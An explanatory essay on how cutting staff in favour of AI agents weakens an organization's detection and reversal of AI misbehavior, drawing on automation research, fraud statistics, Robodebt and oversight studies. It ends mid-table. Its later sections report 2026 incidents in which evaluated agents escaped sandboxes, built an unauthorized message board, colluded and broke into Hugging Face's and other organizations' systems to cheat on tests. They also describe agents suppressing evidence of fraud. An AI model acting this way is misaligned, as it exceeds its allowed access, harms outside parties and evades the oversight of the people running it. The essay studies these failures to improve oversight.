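# How replacing staff with AI affects an organization's ability to notice and reverse AI misbehavior

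## The argument and its assumptions

When an organization gives its employees' work to AI systems, it changes who is in a position to see those systems misbehave and who could do the work if the systems had to stop. Psychologists who studied automated factories and cockpits worried about this decades ago. AI safety researchers have since connected it to a newer and more contested concern that some AI systems may pursue goals their developers never intended, and may become harder to correct the longer they run.

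A hypothetical company cuts its finance department from 200 people to 10 and delegates tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves using software tools. The agents match invoices to orders, pay suppliers and close the books each month. The ten remaining employees supervise by approving large payments, checking a sample of the small ones, and answering alerts from an AI monitor, which is an AI system that watches the work of other AI systems.

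The example is deliberately extreme. CFO Brew's *AI is coming for finance jobs* (2025) reports that several finance leaders at a 2025 conference said they were not laying people off because of AI but did not plan to grow their teams much either. Even KPMG's *AI joins the organisation chart*, a consultancy's proposal for putting agents into finance, estimates that AI could take over 40 to 52 percent of the effort in budgeting and forecast preparation, well short of the 95 percent cut imagined here.

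Suppose that in March one agent starts to book supplier rebates before the company has earned them, because early rebates bring the monthly result closer to the forecast and the agent's instructions strongly emphasize hitting the forecast. In the old department, a payables clerk might well have noticed by April, even though nobody had told her to look for premature rebates, because she would have been reconciling that supplier's account anyway and the numbers would not have matched the supplier's statement. In the new department, each entry is small and well formed, the monitor raises no alert, and an outside auditor finds the pattern the following January. The detection lag, which is the time between an AI system's misbehavior and its recognition by someone able to act on it, is ten months.

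The company then wants to reverse the change. Reversal means taking a function back from an AI system, whether people, older software or a different AI system then performs it. If people will take over, the company depends on its skill reserve, the human ability it still has when it cannot use or trust its AI system or automated checker. Three years after the cuts, that reserve may be small. Most of the department has gone, and the ten who stayed may have suffered deskilling, meaning that they have lost abilities through lack of practice or never acquired them because AI did the work that would have taught them.

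Competent supervisors could also miss the rebates through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to flag. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish this bias from decayed competence and from a third problem, in which an expert has not been following the current situation. Refresher training may restore a rusty skill, but Gan and Gan cite older research in which training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, even among experts.

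None of this necessarily makes the smaller department worse. Two hundred people also misbook rebates, and occasionally one of them steals. Whether the smaller department is worse depends on the oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight that AI work needs and the oversight it gets. A company with very reliable agents might not need much oversight.

### The six premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs like this:

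1. Staff who do the work notice misbehavior that nobody had the job of looking for.
2. Replacing those staff with AI removes that source of detection.
3. The ability to do the work fades in the people who stay, or leaves with the people who go.
4. So the organization finds AI misbehavior later and needs longer to undo it.
5. Some deployed AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers and users intend, in ways that get worse if nobody corrects them.
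6. Correction can therefore come too late.

The first four premises concern automation of any kind. If true, they apply even to a payroll program from the 1980s, and evidence about automation in hospitals and cockpits bears on them directly. Premise 5 concerns only misaligned AI. Premise 6 is harder to classify. Any automated system can do irreversible damage, for example by paying a supplier that then disappears. But AI safety researchers mean a point of no return, after which people can no longer correct the system or undo its effects. The preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* describes the extreme form, a misaligned system that, unlike a payroll program, is capable enough to resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

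The argument depends on timing. Let D be the detection lag, R the time that reversal takes, and T the time from the first misbehavior to the point of no return. Correction comes too late when D + R > T. According to premises 1 to 4, replacing staff increases D and R. Premise 5 gives the reason to think T is finite for some systems. Someone can therefore accept that skills fade and detection comes late but still reject the conclusion if they think T is very long, because slow correction would then add to the losses but still come in time. If T were a matter of minutes, 200 accountants would be no more use than 10. The argument matters when T is between these extremes, so that a few weeks or months of delay decide whether correction comes in time.

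Premise 2 is open to question because something else might replace the detection that the clerks provided, including the AI agents themselves. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that an artificial agent can observe the behavior of its user and of other agents around it, and could in principle report on both. However, in an experiment described in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), AI agents given the task of maximizing a company's profit were shown evidence of fraud and violent crime. Across 16 recent models, the agents suppressed the evidence in a majority of instances. The experiment tested complicity in human wrongdoing rather than silence about another agent's bookkeeping, so it leaves open what a well-designed monitor would do. But it does count against assuming that agents will take on the reporting role of staff without being trained for it.

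Adding monitors helps only up to a point. Dung and Mai stress that the success of layered protections against AI failure depends on how far the layers fail independently. In a correlated failure, several safeguards or systems fail together because they share a cause. If the company bought its bookkeeping agents and its monitor from the same developer, both might miss the same rebates.

### Where the premises come from

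Premises 3 and 4 go back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the control of industrial processes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, but automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

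Bainbridge began with the operator's job of taking over from the automation. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching may now perform like a novice. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the process fades too, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they build this sort of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge mentioned that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

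Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happened. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. A long delay in detecting a failure can therefore result from automation that works well until it can no longer compensate.

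She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She proposed keeping the automation but giving operators more practice, either by having them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by giving them simulators. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training.

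Bainbridge only partly supports premise 1, that staff notice what nobody asked them to look for. She says manual operators notice abnormal behavior in the variables they watch as part of their control task, but may be poor at noticing changes in others. The clerk, who doesn't search the ledger for problems, catches the rebate because it comes up in her work. Two hundred people see a lot in their work, but the old department could also have missed misbehavior that didn't affect anyone's ordinary tasks.

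In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They add that an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can meaningfully review them, and that checking only the finished output does not reliably catch its errors. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies. Gan and Gan review the evidence from medicine and aviation and find that, in both fields, people who routinely work with automation perform worse without it, but they find no evidence that isolates the mechanism.

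The case for premise 5 comes from a separate literature. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how misaligned systems could spread through an economy without any dramatic beginning. Training keeps whichever systems score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because performing well would gain it influence, so people couldn't tell from a high score whether a system was seeking influence or simply doing its task as intended. Early on, an influence-seeking system would make itself useful and look harmless. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He found some reassurance in how gradually training changes systems, since a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to game the test. His post is also a source for premise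 6, since he expected society eventually to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a correlated failure.

In the 2019 discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failures of alignment make the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that nothing goes wrong. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2019 discussion, doubted that people could stay in partial control for long. He thought that people with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, whereas people who had lost the power to reverse the damage would go on to lose almost all control. If he is right, the outcome depends heavily on whether people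 keep that power through a fairly short period, which makes fading skill and slow detection more important. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave a reason to expect the ability to reverse damage to shrink. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but AI is likely to take over that work too.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to whole societies. Its central claim is that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human labor and thought, so they cannot stray too far from what people need; even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus. If AI does the work, institutions lose that dependence, deliberate steering weakens too,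 and the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human labor and thought. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill once they expect AI to take over the task. Skills could then start to decline before any AI system arrives.

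*Gradual Disempowerment* does not need premise 5, because its argument does not require any single AI system to disobey anyone. The paper states explicitly that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. It therefore supports the idea that human staff constrain institutions in ways that job descriptions don't record. It does not provide evidence that AI systems are misaligned, and it relies more on history and incentives than on measurement.

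### Two arguments that resemble it

People often conflate this argument with the claim that unemployment is harmful. At a 2023 hearing, US Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, by jesswhittles, describes the mockery that followed and then half defends the senator, since people whose work nobody needs might end up with little control over the resources they live on. But the essay separates the harm to individuals without jobs from the loss of human control, and the two call for different policies. A basic income helps a lot with lost wages but doesn't address the loss of control. Some jobs also matter far more than others for keeping humans in control.

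In the finance department, too, the loss of detection is separate from the employees' loss of income. If the company paid its 190 former employees their full salaries for life, there would still be nobody reading the supplier statements. A firm could also lose detection without laying anyone off, by moving its accountants to sales or not replacing those who retire.

The other related argument concerns leaders who misuse an obedient AI workforce. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators rely on other people, and warns that heads of state or company executives could replace those people with AI systems loyal to them alone. Here too the departing staff were a safeguard, but against the person giving the orders, because they could refuse an order or blow the whistle. A finance director who wants to hide a loss needs accountants to go along with it, and a perfectly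 obedient agent would. Making agents obey their users more reliably would weaken premise 5 and make this kind of abuse easier. Forethought therefore holds that the risk of a coup exists whether or not developers learn to align AI.

The two dangers can overlap in a single AI system. Forethought also considers secret loyalties, where an executive has AI systems built to serve him covertly while they appear to work for everyone. Such a system would pursue goals that other people in the organization never intended, and they would have the same trouble noticing it.

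## How employees detect problems, and why reviewers of AI work may detect fewer

A payables clerk who catches a premature rebate goes through several steps and could fail at any of them. She sees the supplier's own statement, and it looks wrong compared with what she remembers of that supplier. Then she probably asks the person at the next desk whether there is a new arrangement, since most oddities have an innocent explanation and a false alarm is embarrassing. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can refuse to post the entry and tell her manager. If she suspects the manager, she can go to internal audit, or outside the company to a regulator or a journalist.

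*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally," because an organization has to designate and train people for it. Regulators have good reason to want oversight defined this way, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems, and somebody has to be able to check that they do. But the definition excludes problems that employees catch incidentally, as the clerk did. A company could fill every oversight role the paper describes and still lose this kind of detection, because hardly any of it is in a job description.

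### How frauds come to light

Fraud is the closest comparable area with decades of data on who detects misconduct. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases in which people stole from or deceived their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 24 percent of the cases. These proportions change little between editions. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) reports 43 and 52 percent.

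That is decent evidence that staff notice things nobody asked them to look for, but 24 percent probably overstates the share of detections a company would lose along with its staff. Customers sent another 21 percent of the tips and vendors 11 percent, and both groups would still be there after the cuts. Audits would also have caught some of the frauds that employees reported, though later. Finally, frauds that nobody found are missing from the survey, so employees detect a smaller share of all fraud than of the cases it covers.

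The typical fraud in the 2026 survey went undetected for 12 months, in organizations that still had their staff. So it is optimistic to assume that a clerk in the old finance department would spot the rebates within a month, and the new department's ten-month detection lag would be unremarkable among ordinary human frauds. The comparison is a little unfair to the clerk, because if she catches a problem within weeks, her manager may settle it without calling a fraud examiner, and then the case never reaches ACFE.

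It also seems to matter whether employees have somewhere to report what they see. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), frauds lasted 12 months and caused a median loss of $100,000 at organizations with a fraud hotline, compared with 18 months and $200,000 at those without one. Organizations that set up hotlines probably do other things well too, so the hotlines may not explain the whole difference.

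Colleagues detect fraud partly by watching the fraudster, which limits how far these figures carry over to AI. In the 2026 survey, ACFE found that 84 percent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign. The signs associated with the largest losses include refusing to take vacations and being unusually close to a vendor. An AI agent that misbooks rebates doesn't show signs like these, so its supervisor has to find the problem in the records. However, replacing 190 people with software also removes 190 people who might have committed the kind of employee fraud that the ACFE surveys cover.

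*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at big US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator responsible for this kind of fraud, 7 percent. Financial rewards made a large difference. In health care, where US law often lets a whistleblower collect part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, against 14 percent in industries where such rewards were not available. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that, as a result of speaking up, they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many other employees probably knew something and kept quiet, so a headcount overstates the number of people who would report a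 problem.

### When staff notice and nobody acts

A detection lag ends only when someone able to act recognizes the problem, and the employee who sees it first often can't act. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case. From 2015 the government used an automated calculation, far simpler than anything people now call AI, to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. It took a person's annual earnings from tax office records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income from January on, the calculation would show A$1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight of unemployment.

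Under the earlier process, officers investigated such mismatches by hand and could ask the employer when the person had worked. Robodebt dropped most of that checking and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal."

The Commission also found that people inside the government had noticed the problems. In 2014, before the scheme began, departmental lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. Compliance officers who handled the cases saw false debts and reported them, and one officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in 2017. The government still kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019, by which time the scheme had affected more than 400,000 people.

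Robodebt supports premise 2 of the argument about replacing staff. An officer doing the manual check would have seen the true dates of employment, and removing the check let the false debts through. But the case weakens another part of the argument, because the remaining officers noticed the false debts anyway and their noticing changed very little for years. Gaube and colleagues warn about oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A company that keeps all 200 of its accountants but ignores their reports has the same problem, whether or not it uses AI.

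### How much the number of observers matters

A rough calculation separates the effect of headcount from the effect of being ignored. The numbers in it are an illustration and do not come from any measurement. Suppose that each of N employees has the same probability p of noticing a certain piece of misbehavior in a given month, and that they notice independently of each other. One employee misses it with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them notices is

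1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01, the chance that at least one person notices in a given month is 87 percent for 200 employees, 18 percent for 20, and about 10 percent for the ten people left in the finance department. If that chance is the same every month, the average wait until someone notices is one month divided by the chance, or a little over one month for 200 people, five and a half months for 20, and ten and a half months for ten. In this simple model, once the department is small, halving its staff nearly doubles the detection lag D.

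If managers ignore half of all sightings at random, the effect is the same as halving p. The probability that someone notices the problem and is taken seriously falls to 63 percent for 200 people and to about 10 percent for 20. The larger department loses less than half of its detection because several people often notice the same problem, so a second report may succeed where the first failed. This only helps if each report has a separate chance of being accepted. If every report goes to one manager, who has a 50 percent chance of dismissing them all, the problem is recognized only 43 percent of the time in a department of 200.

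A shared blind spot similarly lowers the chance of detection. If there is a 30 percent chance that nobody in the department can see the misbehavior, perhaps because everyone works from the same summary screen, the chance that someone detects it becomes 0.7 × [1 − (1 − p)^N], which is 61 percent for 200 people and 13 percent for 20. Hiring more people can never raise the chance of detection above 70 percent. If the misbehavior is certain to fall in the blind spot, that chance is zero regardless of the number of people.

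The least realistic assumption is that everyone has the same p. In a real department, most people never touch the supplier's account. Suppose that 198 of the 200 have no chance of noticing, and that the other two each have a 60 percent chance. The department then notices 84 percent of the time, about as often as before. If the company keeps 20 people chosen at random, the figure drops to about 12 percent. It stays at 84 percent if the 20 include those two. A company could therefore cut its staff very deeply without losing much detection if it knew who caught what, but nobody records incidental detection.

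The remaining staff could also compensate by each noticing more. For 20 people to match the original 200, each would need a 9.6 percent chance of noticing, nearly ten times as high as before. That might be possible, because a reviewer is paid to look for problems, whereas the clerk noticed the rebates while doing something else. Whether 20 people can supervise as well as 200 therefore depends heavily on how well people review machines' work.

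### Why reviewers miss things

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews several decades of experiments on people who monitor machines or take advice from them. Complacency, in which people stop checking an automated system closely enough, appeared mainly when monitoring competed with other tasks. The ten employees who stayed in the finance department have other tasks, so this risk applies to them. The paper also concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If the same reassuring dashboard sways everyone on a team, their judgments are not independent, and the N in the formula is closer to one than to ten.

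People can also lose track of what an automated system is doing even while watching it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide afterwards than those who had worked by hand. They could still perceive the relevant data but understood less of what it meant. Human-factors researchers call this loss of situation awareness, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively following the system's solution. Participants who still made part of the decision themselves lost less situation awareness.

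These experiments used equipment that was primitive by today's standards. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make the same problems worse, partly because the supervisor is usually also the user, so the person who has to stop the agent when it goes wrong also wants the job finished quickly. Many agents ask permission before they continue. Each request calls for an expert judgment about the proposed step, what it might break and where the whole plan is heading. But the requests keep coming and most of them are harmless, so people begin to approve them without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue.

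Checking all of an AI's work is rarely practical. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to supervise an AI system that had graded student tests. Each group had 20 minutes to review 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. They also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though there is no obvious reason to expect the errors to be there.

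For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents in their jobs. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers put considerable effort into supervision before an agent started. They drafted plans with it, divided the work into small pieces, and in some cases listed things it must never delete.

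Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it. Most never went looking through its reasoning, and they picked up trouble from crude signs, such as a run that took far too long. Most of the checking came afterwards, when the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
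- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave two different agents the same prompt and felt safer when the answers agreed. Comparing answers is a sensible way to catch random mistakes, but it doesn't help when both agents make the same mistake.

These shortcuts may be good enough for ordinary bugs, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call them necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But the agent writes the plan and the summary, and sometimes the tests too. The payables clerk compared the ledger with a document written by the supplier, whereas a reviewer who checks an agent's work against the agent's own summary has no independent document to compare it with. If the agent is misaligned or has misunderstood the task, the summary may well contain the same error as the work.

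Not everyone in the interviews worked this way. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Another sometimes reviewed agents' changes to an existing codebase more strictly than a human colleague's. The participants handed over fairly small tasks, which made it less risky not to watch the agents. Their experience may be a poor guide to agents that work alone for hours, where a quick look at the end has to cover far more. Even on these small tasks, participants found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One spent quite a while working out how the code worked in order to change something like a font size.

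Mitchell and colleagues suggest that weak review could make later AI systems harder to review, because developers often train AI systems on signals of human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Each step is plausible, but they do not measure the whole feedback loop. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, and that agents are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. The first point seems right, but their evidence that people are failing to adapt is weaker. It includes self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays. To show that people take shortcuts, they cite the Dhanorkar interviews,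 which share an author with their own paper.

### A company where AI wrote most of the code

Interviews about how people review can't show how often they look closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has much better data on this, taken from a mid-sized software company's records from January 2024 to April 2026. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the software that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year, and they did it in ten months. By April 2026, the company was labeling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

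| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The 2.09-fold increase in output comes from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The number of people who reviewed code grew by half, but the number of pull requests roughly tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Although the study isn't about layoffs, halving the number of reviewers while keeping the work constant would have much the same effect on the attention each change receives.

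The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. The total number of changes tripled, and the share without any human review rose from 11 to 32 percent, so roughly nine times as many changes had no human reviewer. The number with a human comment rose by about two thirds, which means people did more careful review in total, but it covered a much smaller part of the code.

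Review thinned for all changes, and reviewers don't seem to have been especially lax about AI-authored ones. He et al. compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored changes were just as likely to get a human reviewer, drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get through review.

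The share of pull requests that were reverts, or changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests. If human review had been catching a lot of bad code, one would expect more bad code to reach the product and be reverted. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository in the week or two after one of their AI-authored changes went in.

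This is fairly direct evidence against the argument. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reverts, the AI reviewers may have caught them just as well, or the AI may have written better code than people had. In any of these cases, the company replaced much of its human checking without a visible decline in quality during the study. Anyone who expected reduced human review to cause trouble within months should now be less confident.

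The result is much weaker evidence about misbehavior that nobody sees. People revert a change only after noticing a problem, so the revert rate is roughly the share of changes that are bad multiplied by the chance that someone notices a bad one. The rate would have stayed flat if that share had doubled and the chance of noticing had halved. This seems unlikely for ordinary bugs, since people tend to complain when software crashes, whether or not anyone reviewed it. It is quite possible for something like the premature rebates, which don't crash anything and make the monthly figures look better.

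He and colleagues warn that a growing volume of changes lowers the share that are reverted, that developers may have given AI the safer work, and that their measures miss many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems. They take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms. The study also covers only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, where conditions for AI were unusually good.

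### Whether the oversight gap widens

Whether reduced review leaves too little oversight depends on how much oversight the work needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight work needs and the oversight it gets, in AI companies that automate their own research. Most of its reasoning applies to other workplaces. The paper distinguishes actual oversight from an organization's capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools it could use. Some of this capacity may go unused, as when a company has experts who could review code but assigns them to build features because review costs money.

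Automation could also narrow the gap. If AI does the routine work, people have more time to supervise. Agents leave detailed logs and written reasoning, so an auditor can trace their work more easily than a person's, provided the logs are accurate. An employer can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would find intolerable. AI oversight tools may be better or cheaper than human reviewers, and more capable systems may make fewer mistakes than people do, so their work would need less checking. The flat revert rates fit this last possibility.

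Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect a wider gap. A company that automates its research may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. Those who stay work less closely with the code and may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognize errors. AI errors may also be harder for people to spot than human errors. AI systems produce much more work per day, which increases the need for checking, and the need grows further if they make mistakes more often than people. Faster progress could also raise the stakes of each decision while leaving less time to think about it.

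Several of these effects could either widen or narrow the gap between the oversight that AI work needs and the oversight it gets. Most obviously, automation frees up time, which people could spend on supervision or, as Chan and colleagues point out, on moving faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people commented on more changes than before, so oversight grew, but the amount of work grew faster. Whether the gap widened depends on how much checking an average AI-authored change needs, and we can't determine that from the revert rate.

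Chan and colleagues propose a measurement that would come closer. A company would go back over AI-generated work, record which pieces were defective, and group the results by how much oversight each piece had received. If the closely reviewed work had as many defects as the rest, the reviewers weren't catching much. People tend to review the riskiest work most closely, so the comparison would need some care. Chan and colleagues consider this the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, which may explain why counts of pull requests are easier to find than counts of missed errors.

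Mitchell and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This amounts to measuring p. They also suggest watching for approvals that get faster even though the work hasn't become simpler. They admit that both methods are forms of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

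The finance department could run a small version of the test. With the auditor's knowledge, someone would misbook ten rebates and count how many the staff reported by the end of the month. The company would need to run the test both before and after the 190 people leave, because it couldn't measure the old department's performance once they were gone.

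## Who noticed when AI agents misbehaved in 2026, and whether AI monitors can replace staff

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice a problem, but not what an organization then does about it. A real case from 2026 shows both. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events, from which readers can work out who saw the agents misbehaving, when, and how they responded.

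The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. They ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board they had improvised to communicate. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

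An agent that breaks into another company to cheat on a test is misaligned in the sense of premise 5, but it is very different from the patient, influence-seeking system that Christiano described. OpenAI attributes the break-in to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

### Eight weeks of warnings

On May 12, an agent that needed a file it could not reach posted the first message on the message board. By May 26, agents were getting onto the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of the internet access, so people noticed both problems early. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

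On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the internal service that supplied them with software packages. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. The responders' diagnosis was largely right. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

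A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service, which went down late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and this time responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they were running a rebuilt version with the known weakness blocked, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. Within about a day agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board.

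OpenAI had repaired the software without dealing with the agents' behavior. OpenAI writes that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time, although responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

The fullest account of what the agents did next is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on July 11.

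Hugging Face acted first, shutting the agents out on July 13 and disclosing a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about a different problem. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators, who were looking into the same incident, had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

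OpenAI was somewhat lucky to make the connection when it did, because the activity that triggered the July 19 alert was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. Without that alert, OpenAI might not have made the connection until Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

### Who knew and who could act

At least two groups inside OpenAI had seen part of the problem by the end of June. The internal team had seen the message board and the internet access, and the on-call responders had connected the board to a particular evaluation. The responders advised against stopping the run, so they evidently had some influence over whether it continued. OpenAI does not say who made the final decision. As one of its remedies, it promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity in a misalignment incident, which suggests that this was not clear enough before.

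If the on-call staff had the power to stop the run themselves, the detection lag for the June break-in was about a day, and what followed was a bad decision by people who knew the facts. If they didn't, the lag lasted until July 5, when responders with that power found the break-in.

OpenAI gives an organizational explanation for the missed signals. It says that behavior like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams. The timeline makes this seem plausible. In May, one team saw agents behaving oddly. In June, what looked like hacking came from a hacking test, so it might not have alarmed somebody on call. In July, the agents' traffic crashed a service, and engineers rebuilt it and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. Each response makes some sense by itself, but somebody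 who knew about all three events would have had much better reason to keep the evaluations switched off.

The earlier calculation about the number of observers covers only the chance that somebody notices. At OpenAI somebody had noticed by late May, so more observers would have helped only if one of them had been more persistent or had known whom to tell. Robodebt went wrong in a similar way, but over years instead of weeks.

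OpenAI still had the internal team, responders and leaders who should have dealt with this, so the incident is not evidence that job cuts delayed detection. It shows that a company can keep its staff and still fail to act on what they see. Fewer staff might have made things worse, or a smaller group might have talked to each other more. We can't tell which from this incident.

It also gives some support to automated detection. People noticed first, but automated systems raised the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19. The June alert came within about a day of the break-in, and the weak point was how people decided to respond to it.

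### How long recognition took

Other incidents in 2026 also took a long time to become known. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The table lists that case alongside the stages of the Hugging Face incident, a case involving Google's Gemini, and access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance program.

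| Misbehavior | Began | Who recognized it, and when | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
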